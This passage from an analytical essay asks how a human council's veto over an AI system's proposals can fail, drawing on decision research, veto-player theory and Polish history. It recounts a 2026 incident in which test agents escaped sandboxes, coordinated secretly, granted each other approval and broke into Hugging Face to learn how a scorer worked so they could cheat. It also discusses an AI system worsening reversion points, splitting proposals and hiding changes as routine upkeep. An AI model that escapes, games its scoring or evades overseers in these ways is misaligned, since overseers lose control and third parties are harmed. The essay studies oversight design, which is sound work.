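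### Benefits postponed and benefits lost for good

A delay that only postpones a benefit for a society can deny it entirely to some of its members. If the council holds up the vaccination programme for a year, the country can still have the vaccine later, but the people who die during that year cannot. Delaying the bridge to the island by a year loses a year of cheaper travel, and perhaps the life of a patient whom an ambulance would have reached in time. Refusing the reservoir for a decade lost only a third of its benefit, but refusing a vaccine for a year during a short epidemic could lose nearly all of the vaccine's benefit.

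The online reference entry *Astronomical waste* similarly distinguishes between the loss from delaying humanity's expansion into space and the loss if that expansion fails or goes badly. Under Bostrom's 2003 argument, the loss from delay looks small only if the expansion eventually happens.

A pause might never end, however. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom describes how decision-makers could keep putting off a launch because each new date feels too soon when it arrives. The same could happen if the people in charge were always healthy and fairly young, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait. Competition between developers would probably prevent this. He is more worried about a single dominant body with broad discretion over timing, which is what the council would be.

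*Astronomical Waste* counts any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential risk, even if nobody dies. Suppose launching superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of extinction, and a ten-year pause would cut this to 10%. If the pause ends, it raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 90%. But if a permanent ban would be as great a loss as extinction, the pause is worthwhile only if it has less than about an 11% chance of becoming permanent.

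## Status-quo bias, and cases where the status quo is the danger

A pause can also outlast its reasons because people get used to it. Status-quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option simply because it is already in place. Anyone with the power to block is exposed to this bias, because refusing usually keeps things as they are. Hamilton counted keeping things as they are as a merit of the veto, but it is a merit only when the status quo is tolerable.

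### Experiments on keeping what one has

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave questionnaires to 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree. Each question described a decision with two to four options. Some students saw a version in which every option was new, while others saw the same options with one described as the present arrangement. In one question, students divided a road-safety budget between safer cars and safer highways. When all four divisions were new, 18% of the students chose to spend 70% of the money on cars, compared with 52% when the agency was already spending its money that way.

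The effect was usually smaller than this. Across the questions, the share of students who chose an option when it was the status quo was roughly

0.17 + 0.83 × N,

where N is the share who chose it in the neutral version. If two options would each attract half of the students when both were new, making one of them the status quo raises its share to about 59%.

The formula describes a population in which 17% of people always keep what they have and the rest judge every option as if it were new. A council that behaved the same way would refuse 17% of proposals whatever their merits and judge the others as before. It would stop about 59% of the harmful proposals instead of 50%, but also 21% of the good ones instead of 5%. In the original example of 1,000 proposals, the total would fall from 409 to about 340. The bias would improve the total only if the council's judgement were so poor, or the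 stakes so high, that it should refuse every proposal anyway.

Students answering hypothetical questions for no money may not be a good guide to how a council would behave, so Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real choices. Harvard's employees could change their health plan every year, but in most years fewer than 4% did. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 23% of recent arrivals. University teachers could change, at no cost, how they split new pension contributions between bonds and shares, but only 28% had ever done so.

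Some of this may have been sensible, since a patient who changed health plans might lose a doctor she trusted. When Harvard introduced a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan that still let patients choose their doctors, hundreds of employees moved to it in the first year.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the original questions with two online samples of 311 and 316 people. They considered the first study too small to measure the effects precisely. The bias appeared again when people divided the road-safety budget, invested an inheritance or chose between jobs, but there was little sign of it when they chose the colour of a car. One possible reason is that changing the colour of a car on order costs almost nothing and has a predictable result, while a new job could mean moving house and working with strangers. Part of the apparent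 bias may therefore be a reasonable response to drawbacks of switching that the questions left out.

Warning the council about the bias might not help much. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser discussed the results with their students, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they themselves had.

### Reluctance to act

Refusing a vaccine keeps things as they are, but it also avoids causing a death by one's own action. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the disease completely, but its side effects would kill some children. The students had to choose the highest death rate from side effects at which the government should still require the vaccine.

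Any rate below 10 would save lives overall, but only 9% of the students accepted a rate of 9 or more. Most set a limit between 1 and 8, and 23% would accept no deaths from the vaccine. But when the vaccine would kill only children who would otherwise have died of the disease, 47% accepted a rate of 9. Many students evidently gave more weight to a death the vaccine caused than to one it could have prevented.

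In a second experiment, students would, on average, vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000 children. This limit fell to about 4.4 when they learned that only certain children were susceptible to the side effects, even though no test could identify those children and the overall risk was the same. Mentioning the missing information made students more cautious. A council could make the same mistake by waiting for information nobody can provide, even though waiting has quasi-option value only if information will arrive.

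These samples were small, and Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether such studies show either an omission or a bias. A parent who turns down a doctor's offer of a vaccine has arguably acted too. Ritov and Baron also mention earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility preferred action to inaction, and the same could be true of council members.

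Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so a preference for the status quo is hard to tell apart from a preference for inaction. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-quo and omission biases*, separated them with stories in which things would change unless somebody acted. People preferred to do nothing, even though this led to change. The status-quo bias in earlier studies was therefore at least partly a reluctance to act.

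If a council is biased toward inaction, its rules determine which outcome that bias favors. When Congress removed the FDA's sixty-day limit in 1962, for example, doing nothing went from letting a new drug onto the market to keeping it off. A council could let bridges go ahead unless it objected, but require its explicit approval for any organism that spreads by itself. Neither rule helps with a project that is already running, because halting it always takes an action, so a council that readily withholds approval may still be slow to halt a project.

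### The reversal test

Since a preference for the status quo can be reasonable, the council needs a way to tell when it is not. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) suggests one for proposals to change the amount of something. Anyone who thinks an increase would be bad should also consider a decrease. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should be able to explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Few of the possible amounts can be better than both, so the present one is unlikely to be among them by chance. If she has no explanation, status-quo bias is a likely reason for her view.

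Suppose the AI system proposes expanding forest from 30% to 35% of the country, and the council refuses because farmers would lose land. The council should then consider a plan to cut forest to 25%, which would give farmers more land. If it would refuse that too, it needs a reason to think 30% is about right. The present figure probably results from centuries of clearing and planting by people who weren't aiming for it.

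The council could reply that the country has adapted to the forest it has. Bostrom and Ord accept that this kind of answer can succeed. They say the United States, for example, might be right to keep its traditional units even if the metric system is better, because switching would be so expensive. But they point out that a country pays for a change once, while the benefits can be permanent.

They propose a second test of whether such costs explain a refusal. Suppose a tree disease is about to reduce the forest to 25%, and the council approves new planting to keep it at 30%. Years later the disease dies out, and the lost woods will grow back and bring the total to 35%. If the council would not approve felling trees to stay at 30%, it apparently doesn't think 35% is worse, even counting the cost of adjusting to it.

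Bostrom and Ord devised this test for a debate about raising human intelligence, and their example used a poison in the water supply instead of a tree disease. The test may not remove every bias. Letting the trees grow requires no action, so the council might refuse to fell them out of the same reluctance to act that Ritov and Baron found.

The reversal test is least useful for proposals that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. A plan to release a self-spreading bacterium has no obvious opposite for the council to consider. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is also less decisive for very large changes, because the best amount is more likely to lie within a wide range than within a narrow one. They also accept that leaving things alone can be prudent when the possible gains are small and the possible losses very large, but add that surprises can be good as well as bad.

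Another reason to favour what exists is that it has a record, which a new design lacks. If the old dam has stood for a hundred years, its yearly risk of collapse has probably been below 3%, because at 3% it would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting that long. But the record is only weak evidence against smaller risks. At a yearly risk of 0.2%, the dam would still have had an 82% chance of lasting the century.

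### State risk and step risk

An EA Forum reference entry credits Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) with the distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from staying in a particular situation and grows with the time spent there, so even a risk of 0.2% a year adds up. The risk of an asteroid hitting the Earth is a state risk as long as nobody can deflect one. People face a step risk once, when they move from one situation to another.

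Suppose the old dam has a 0.2% chance of collapsing each year, and the AI system proposes to replace it with one that will not collapse. The work itself has a 5% chance of causing the same flood. If the council refuses, the chance of a flood is only about 2% over the first ten years, so refusing looks much safer. Over n years it is

1 − 0.998ⁿ,

which passes 5% after about 26 years and reaches 18% after a century. A council that refuses for good has therefore chosen the greater risk, unless the country will stop needing the dam within 26 years.

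The break-even point depends on how the old dam's risk changes and how much the new dam would reduce it. If the old dam weakens and its yearly risk grows by 5% each year, refusing becomes the riskier choice after about 17 years. If the new dam would only halve the yearly risk, the break-even point comes after about 51 years. A flood in twenty years is also less bad for people now living near the dam than a flood today, which is a reason for them to tolerate the old dam for longer.

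A temporary refusal may be sensible even when a permanent one would be a mistake. If engineers can cut the risk of the replacement work by a tenth each year, the council should wait about nine years, until that risk has fallen to about 1.9%. The total chance of a flood, including the years of waiting, would then be 3.7% instead of 5%. If the engineers make no progress, each year of waiting adds to the danger.

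Bostrom applied the distinction to advanced AI. He treated the arrival of superintelligence mainly as a step risk, which more time to prepare could reduce. But superintelligence might also protect people from state risks such as asteroids, and they remain exposed to those risks while they wait for it. That exposure counts against a long pause, as ordinary deaths do in his 2026 timing model.

### How a proposer can use a bad reversion

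The dam becomes dangerous as it ages, but a proposer can also benefit when rejecting the proposal would be dangerous. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained how in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to voters. If they reject it, a fixed outcome, called the reversion, takes effect.

Suppose the AI system runs the country's computing centres and asks for a share of the national budget to pay for them. The council would like to give it 10%, and dislikes a share that is too high as much as one that is too low by the same amount. If the centres would receive 8% after a refusal, the council will accept anything up to 12%, because 12% is no further from its ideal than 8% is. If a refusal would leave them with 2%, so that hospitals lost the systems they depend on, the council will accept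 up to 18%. When the reversion is below the council's ideal, the most it will accept is

2 × ideal − reversion.

A system trying to get as much money as possible would propose 12% in the first case and 18% in the second. The council has the same ideal and the same right to refuse in both cases. Only the result of refusing differs, so whoever can make the reversion worse can get the council to agree to more.

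Romer and Rosenthal tested their model of a budget-maximising official on school budgets in Oregon, where voters had to approve spending above a legal limit. In some districts this limit was too low to keep the schools open. Their model fitted actual spending better than one in which the typical voter got the budget she wanted.

The council would be less exposed if it could turn down 18% and expect a better offer before the cuts began. A tolerable reversion, fixed in advance, would also help. In Spain, the previous year's budget continues if parliament does not pass a new one, while in the United States many government offices close when their funding runs out. Some reluctance to change could even help in bargaining, because a council known to refuse anything not clearly better than the reversion will get more moderate offers.

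None of these defences works well against neglect. If the AI system proposes to scrap the island's ferries, the council can refuse. But if the ferries slowly wear out and the system never proposes new ones, the council has nothing to refuse. When the bridge comes before the council again, refusing it could leave the island with no crossing. The council cannot keep its reversion safe without directive power over maintenance.

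### Why more holders make change harder

A second veto holder can protect the first from such an extreme offer, but can also make a dangerous status quo harder to leave. The political scientist George Tsebelis analyzed both effects in *Veto Players* (2002), which defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary for a change. A proposal can pass only if every veto player likes it at least as much as the status quo.

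Suppose again that the computing centres will receive 2% of the budget if anyone refuses, and that holders with different ideals join one at a time:

| Holder who joins | Her ideal | What she would accept | What all the holders would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 2% to 18% | 2% to 18% |
| Second | 4% | 2% to 6% | 2% to 6% |
| Third | 7% | 2% to 12% | 2% to 6% |
| Fourth | 1% | 0% to 2% | 2% only |

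The second holder stops the AI system from getting 18%. The third makes no difference, because her ideal lies between those of the first two. The fourth makes any change impossible, although the other three would all prefer a higher share. An additional holder can never make change easier, and how much harder she makes it depends on how far her aims differ from everyone else's.

Sah and Stiglitz's committees blocked good projects because their members made mistakes, whereas Tsebelis's veto players may block a proposal they all understand perfectly because they want different things. In a 1999 study of labour laws in western Europe, he found that governments with more disagreement among their coalition parties passed fewer important laws.

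Deadlock can end if the status quo gets bad enough for everyone. If all four holders' homes would flood without a new dam, they would probably agree to build one. But a holder who is safe from the flood, or who profits from it, has no reason to give way.

### The Polish liberum veto

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth gave the power to block to every member of the Sejm, the lower house of its parliament. Nobles considered themselves equals, and each deputy answered to the local assembly that had sent him, so they thought it wrong for a majority to overrule even one deputy. At first, an objection stopped only a single law, and other deputies could often persuade or frighten the objector into giving way. Later, the Sejm treated all the laws of a session as one package. A deputy who opposed one tax could then cancel everything his colleagues had agreed and end the session.

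In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, refused to let a session of the Sejm continue beyond its legal time limit. People often call this the first use of the liberum veto to break up a Sejm, although the session had already run its normal length. In 1669 another deputy ended a session before it had finished its work, and in 1688 a session ended before the members had elected a speaker.

Of the about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws. The historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the liberum veto. Most of the damage came late. During the roughly thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any legislation.

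The rule also let Russia and Prussia, which wanted a weak neighbour, sabotage the country cheaply by bribing a single deputy. If each of 150 deputies independently had only a 1% chance of accepting a bribe, there would be a 78% chance that at least one would accept. Powerful Polish nobles bought vetoes as well. In Tsebelis's terms, a bribed deputy was a veto player who preferred even a harmful status quo to any reform.

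Polish politicians knew about the problem, but an ordinary Sejm could not easily abolish the veto because any member could veto its abolition. They got around this by forming a confederation, a special assembly that decided by majority vote. Reforms between 1764 and 1766 introduced majority voting on most economic and tax questions. Russia opposed further change, and in 1768 it pressured the Sejm into passing laws that protected the veto in important matters. Four years later, Russia, Prussia and Austria took about a third of the country's territory.

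A confederated Sejm met in 1788, voted to enlarge the army to 100,000 men, and in May 1791 adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto. Russia invaded the following year. In 1793 another Sejm, surrounded by Russian troops, accepted a second partition, and in 1795 the three neighbours divided what was left. The veto had kept the state too weak to defend itself for decades, and by the time the reformers abolished it, their neighbours were strong enough to punish them for it.

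Many historians regard the liberum veto as a major cause of the Commonwealth's fall, but not the only one. By Jędruch's count, 21 of the 53 failed sessions ended for reasons other than the veto. Mid-seventeenth-century wars had also ruined much of the country, which lay between three expanding powers. The political scientist Dalibor Roháč credits the veto with restraining kings and helping to preserve religious tolerance while much of Europe was fighting over religion. It protected the nobles fairly well against a tyrannical king, the danger they feared most, but left them exposed to their neighbours' armies, which grew stronger with each generation. Poland did not regain its independence until 1918.

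## Catastrophes that arrive through steps nobody refused

Polish deputies ruined their parliament by using their veto too often, but a council that used its veto sensibly every time could still end up with a catastrophe. Each step towards it might look acceptable, the dangerous step might never come before the council, or the catastrophe might happen without anyone having proposed it.

### Two hundred small risks

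Suppose the AI system makes 200 proposals, each to take over one public service, such as water treatment or air traffic control. Each carries an independent 0.5% risk of an irreversible catastrophe, and the council refuses anything with a risk above 1%. It estimates every risk correctly and approves all 200. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰,

or about 63%. The council made no mistake about any single proposal, but its rule limited the risk of each step and left the total unlimited.

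The total depends on how the risks are related. It would be 0.5% if they all came from one hidden flaw that affected either every service or none, and 100% if no two of the 200 risks could happen together.

A limit on each step also rewards splitting proposals. The council would refuse a single proposal with a 2% risk, but the AI system could divide it into four parts with a risk of 0.5% each and get them all approved.

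Weighing each proposal's benefit against its expected loss works better. If each proposal gains 1 and a catastrophe would lose 1,000, the expected loss is 5, and the council refuses the first proposal. If a catastrophe would lose only 150, the expected loss is 0.75, and the council is right to approve all 200, because it gains 200 and loses about 95 on average. When one body puts every gain and loss on a single scale, and counts each step's full effect given the steps before it, a series of improvements can't leave it worse off on average. Judging steps one at a time can still fail without any factual error if the rule ignores small effects, if different people decide on different steps, or if the deciders' preferences don't fit on a single scale.

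### The railway to Ithaca

In his 1966 article "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", the economist Alfred Kahn described what happens when different people make the decisions. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his example. In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weather. It was also slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost too much money and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had stopped using it.

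In an invented version of Kahn's railway example, 10,000 residents would each pay $20 a year to know that a train would run when the roads were icy. Their combined $200,000 would more than cover the railway's annual loss of $150,000, but no ticket lets a resident pay for a train she doesn't take. Each time she drives, she saves an hour and makes almost no difference to whether the line survives. Kahn argued that a hundred people can each make a small choice without being willing to vote for the combined result.

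The same thing could happen if each of the country's ministries had a veto over its own services. Each might hand its services to the AI system and dismiss its staff, relying on the other ministries to keep people who could run things by hand. A single council should do better because it sees all 200 proposals, as long as it considers their combined effect.

### The self-torturer

One person can also run into trouble alone. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes somebody wearing a device that delivers a constant electric shock. According to *Puzzle of self torturer* (2011), the device has 1,001 settings, from off to excruciating, and neighbouring settings feel the same. Once a week the wearer can compare all the settings, and must then decide whether to move up by one.

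Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* discusses a version in which each move up pays the wearer $100,000 and he can never go back down. Every move looks worthwhile, since $100,000 is a lot of money for a change nobody can feel. The self-torturer understands each choice and takes the option he prefers, but after 1,000 moves he has $100 million and is in so much pain that he would give up all the money to return to the start.

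One reply is that neighbouring settings do differ. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest having the self-torturer try the settings many times in random order and describe each one. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. That would be evidence that the second setting hurts slightly more, so at some point the next $100,000 is no longer worth the added pain. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) similarly holds that the wish to avoid pain is a matter of degree, and that extra money is worth less to someone who is already rich.

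Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now. They also describe a version in which no pain builds up. Each cigarette has a small, independent chance of causing cancer, and a smoker would rather have the next one than not. The choice is the same every time, so on the standard theory she should always smoke or never smoke. Yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few and then stop. The council's 200 proposals have the same structure.

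Others say the self-torturer should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it. White (2017) calls this the most common approach but considers it incomplete. When the self-torturer reaches setting 300, where he planned to stop, setting 301 still feels the same and pays another $100,000, so he needs some further reason to keep to the plan. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that every move is better than staying put but denies that the self-torturer ought always to make it, because a better move can still fail another requirement.

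Tenenbaum and Raffman want a theory that lets a person accept a single offer but requires her to stop somewhere in a long series. They think the standard theory can't do this because it treats the two situations alike. Elson replies in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that their argument fails if the case is only a version of the old puzzle about how many grains make a heap. That puzzle is about vague words, and nobody thinks it requires a new theory of choice.

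The council doesn't have to settle this. Tenenbaum and Raffman's most useful example for the council is a self-torturer with amnesia, who forgets each earlier move and doesn't expect another offer. He acts reasonably every time and still ends up in agony. A council that reads each proposal without a record of what it has already approved is in much the same position. It needs at least to keep that record, and most replies to Quinn also require a stopping point, though they disagree about what makes it binding.

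### Matters that never reach the council

A record of approvals contains only what somebody submitted. In the 1950s, sociologists studying American towns usually found that a few people held most of the power, while political scientists usually found that it was widely spread. Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued in *Two Faces of Power* that both groups had overlooked the power to keep a question from coming up for decision. They developed the idea in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. A nondecision is a choice that somebody prevents others from facing.

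According to a textbook from SLCC Pressbooks, researchers had preferred to study open contests, such as Congress overriding a president's veto, because anyone can see who won. Issues that nobody raises are much harder to study, and critics of Bachrach and Baratz doubted that it was possible. Comparisons can help. Matthew Crenson found in 1971 that East Chicago, a steel town in Indiana, had acted against air pollution in 1949, while neighbouring Gary, where a single steel company dominated, waited until 1962. He concluded that the company's reputation for power had kept the subject off Gary's agenda, with little effort from the company.

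The AI system would have a similar advantage if it decided what counted as a project. It might treat replacing the dam's maintenance crew with its own software as routine upkeep and not tell the council. In the agenda-setter model, the council at least sees the proposal to spend 18% of the budget. Here it would have no proposal to refuse, and its record of sensible refusals would look as good as before.

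The natural remedy is to require approval based on an action's effects and to forbid anything outside an approved list. This stops the proposer from choosing what to submit, but only if the prohibition works or somebody notices when it fails.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, which are virtual computers meant to isolate them from each other and, in this test, from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out of the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

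Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, and were looking for ways to cheat. They already knew how to produce the right answers but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got them, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, and the attack gained them nothing.

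People at OpenAI had approved the test, but nobody asked them to approve the message board, the internet access, the use of strangers' login details or the break-in. The agents did ask each other for approval. They used words like HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared work, and one agent refused another's proposal to email a dataset's owner to request access. One agent paused because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission, even though the second was also a proposer and its approval could not replace that of a separate holder of the power to block.

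Some agents declined to take part, but each could withdraw only itself. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing joined it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note asking other agents for a missing file | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed this and some activity on the message board |
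| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared server | Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff took it offline and began repairs |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
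| 19–20 July | Took control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and connect them with Hugging Face |

OpenAI therefore connected the break-in to its own agents nine days after it began and ten weeks after the first note. It could have stopped the test at any time. The 27 June alert gave staff a decision to make, so letting the test continue was an ordinary failure to recognize danger. OpenAI's technical report says that the leaders handling the July repairs didn't know about the message board or understand its importance, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs.

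OpenAI had a system that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitoring before testing it. Outsiders couldn't check the estimate either. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7–13 July, and its response was outside their inquiry.

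In the incident, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, which is serious for the company but nowhere near an irreversible catastrophe. The incident is better evidence about how a veto fails than about how much harm might follow. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies, so the incident may not be unusual.

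### An outcome nobody proposed

The Hugging Face case at least involved a forbidden act that could be detected. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their civilization without any human or AI doing anything so conspicuous.

They begin by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people even moderately well. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. A government loses tax revenue if it lets its workers starve, and a company closes if nobody will work for it. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of national income for over a century.

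If AI systems do the work more cheaply, institutions no longer depend on people's labor, and people's deliberate control over institutions weakens. Workers nobody needs have no leverage in a strike, and without wages they have little spending to withhold in a boycott. Losing influence over one system then makes it harder to keep influence over the others. Companies that gain from automation can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, who then find it harder to protect their share of the economy.

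Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people get richer while their influence shrinks. Suppose people's incomes start at 60% of the economy and grow by 2% a year, while the whole economy grows by 10%. After 30 years people are 81% richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to about 6%. No single year's growth would give them a reason to object. In the absolute kind, people cannot afford necessities because AI systems bid for the same land and energy. If land prices in this example rose as fast as the whole economy, a household that spent 5% of its income on land at the start would need 48% for the same plot after 30 years.

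None of the council's 200 proposals would be to make people powerless. Each would automate one service, and the services would probably improve.

Some critics expect people to keep finding work, as they did after the spread of steam engines and computers. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, so people could move to harder ones, but AI may be able to do those too. Past labour statistics can't show who is right, because no earlier machine could do most mental work.

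People might also stay in control by owning the AI companies, or by taxing them and sharing the proceeds. This is a good answer to the danger of poverty, but it assumes that the state will keep protecting owners and voters once it no longer needs them as workers. In a follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit complains that critics often rely on one system to fix another. They expect the government to fix the economy, and voters to fix the government, without explaining how voters will keep their power.

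Countries that depend on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes, and many of them are undemocratic. But Norway, which had strong institutions before it found oil, has kept them and saves much of the oil money for its citizens. This suggests that timing matters, and that rules made while people still have bargaining power could last.

Kulveit and colleagues do not think that loyal AI systems are enough, so giving everyone a loyal AI adviser to warn them in time might not prevent a catastrophe. Each company's adviser might correctly report that the company will lose customers unless it automates faster. Advisers could help people negotiate a common limit, but someone would still have to enforce it.

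In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute how fast this process will happen. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, and they expect much of people's work to involve controlling it. If they are right, governments will have time to respond, although people also get used to slow changes more easily.

Kulveit and colleagues explain how such an outcome could arise better than they explain how likely it is. For it to happen, AI must replace most work, governments must fail to respond, and the loss must become too great to reverse. The last condition seems the least certain, because people who still control the courts and the police could presumably reverse a good deal of the loss.

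### How competition removes a veto

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that companies that keep strict human oversight will lose to competitors that don't, because people are too slow to check what AI systems do. The power to refuse could then disappear without anyone abolishing it.

Suppose two banks have people approve every large loan that an AI system recommends, and each earns 10. If one drops human approval, it decides faster, takes customers from the other and earns 13, while the other earns 5. If both drop it, they make more bad loans and earn 8 each. Whatever the other does, each bank earns more without human approval, so both drop it and earn less than if both had kept it.

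Banks that lend without human approval can take over much of the market even if no bank changes its policy. Suppose they start with 1% of the market, and their business grows 20% a year relative to that of banks that require approval. They will have half the market after about 25 years, or after about 94 years if their advantage is only 5% a year. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on how much human checking slows a business down, and a bank that checks only its largest loans may lose very little.

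Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that careless companies keep an advantage for long. They point to self-driving cars, where companies that had serious accidents fell behind a more careful rival. Events in 2026 partly support each side. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added controls and held back its largest training run, which it said significantly set back its research. It was willing to lose time to restore control, but only after its agents had broken into another company. Customers and regulators also notice a car crash quickly, while nobody may notice a gradual loss of influence until it is well advanced.

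If the banks had to ask the council, their requests would be hard to refuse. The first bank would say it wanted to serve customers faster, and the second would say it had to do the same or close. The council could refuse a proposal to abolish it, but might never receive one. It could instead lose its power gradually, as Hamilton feared a president might, by granting permissions that each let one organisation stop asking people. Eventually, refusing could mean shutting down services that nobody else could run.

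### Limiting the total risk

A cap on cumulative risk is the most direct answer to the 200 small risks. If the council allows a total of 5%, it can approve ten proposals at 0.5% each, which add up to 4.9%, and must then refuse the rest. It could approve all 200 under the same cap only if each carried a risk of no more than about one in 3,900. Splitting a proposal into parts gains the AI system nothing, because the parts together use as much of the allowance as the whole.

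The cap is only as reliable as the risk estimates behind it. If each step actually carries a risk of 2.5%, the ten approved steps carry a combined risk of 22%. Few people could tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 2.5% for something that has never happened.

How long the allowance lasts also matters. A 5% cap that resets every decade permits a 40% risk over a century, but one that never resets will eventually block every proposal, including those that would make the country safer. The council could let a new dam add to the allowance, since the dam removes a risk.

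Tenenbaum and Raffman's smoker illustrates a further difficulty. After ten steps without a catastrophe, those ten risks are in the past. The eleventh step carries the same 0.5% risk as the first, so the council may wonder why it should refuse this step after approving the others. But if the council lifted the cap every time it had been lucky, the cap would never stop anything, and the risk as seen from the start would again be 63%. The cap has to work like the self-torturer's plan, which he makes before he knows how tempting the next step will be.

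### Judging proposals together

Kahn's remedy was to offer people the large choice as well as the small ones. According to Living Economics' summary, travellers might have chosen differently if the money spent on roads and airports had been equally available for railways. Markets offer small choices, so only a government can offer the large one, but special interests or a lack of foresight often prevent it from doing so.

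The council could require the AI system to describe how the country would work if all 200 proposals went ahead. American environmental rules of 1978 similarly required federal agencies to consider actions that were "individually minor but collectively significant". Such a description helps when harmless steps become dangerous in combination. For example, the council might learn that no one would be left who could restart the power grid, which it couldn't have learned from any one proposal.

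However, the work grows quickly, since 200 services form 19,900 pairs. If each pair had a one in 100,000 chance of interacting disastrously, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 18%. People could not examine every pair in detail, so the AI system would probably have to do the analysis, and it might miss the same problems it had missed when checking the services individually.

When the council judges proposals together, it should look at their combined effects first and then refuse only those that contribute most to the danger. It would lose less this way than by accepting or refusing them all as one package, as the Polish parliament did.

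### Warnings agreed in advance

Unlike caps and joint assessments, a warning threshold can work without a proposal, because it depends on the state of the country. That makes it the best remedy for gradual disempowerment. The council might decide today that it will approve no more automation if fewer than half of the power stations can run for a month without the AI system. Other useful measures might be the share of national income that goes to workers, or the share of taxes that comes from them. Total output would be a poor measure, since Kulveit and colleagues expect it to rise while people lose influence.

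The threshold must leave time to act. If the share of independent power stations falls by three percentage points a year and training new crews takes five years, a warning at 50% means the share will reach 35% before the crews are ready. The threshold must also trigger a refusal automatically. If it only starts a discussion, the council is in the same position as the self-torturer at setting 300, who is offered one more harmless step.

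In the second route, where nobody submits the dangerous step, the threshold has to apply to behaviour. OpenAI adopted such a rule after the incident. For the most severe alerts, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping is now the default for these alerts, whereas on 27 June staff could let the test continue unless they saw a reason to stop it.

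This will cause needless pauses. Suppose 99 alerts in 100 are false and staff can clear 90% of the false ones in time. They will then pause about ten harmless activities for each dangerous one. That seems acceptable when a pause delays research by a few hours. Thirty minutes is also a long time for AI agents, which exchanged an average of nearly 300 messages and files per half-hour during the incident. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut systems down without waiting for a person, which would be faster but would let another machine decide whether to stop them.

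### Approvals that expire

The council can refuse a new proposal but has no occasion to refuse something it approved years ago. If approvals expire after a fixed term, the AI system has to ask again. The arrangement ends unless the council renews it, so the council doesn't need directive power to end it. This lets the council refuse conditions that have developed gradually, as well as new steps, and use what it has learned since the last approval.

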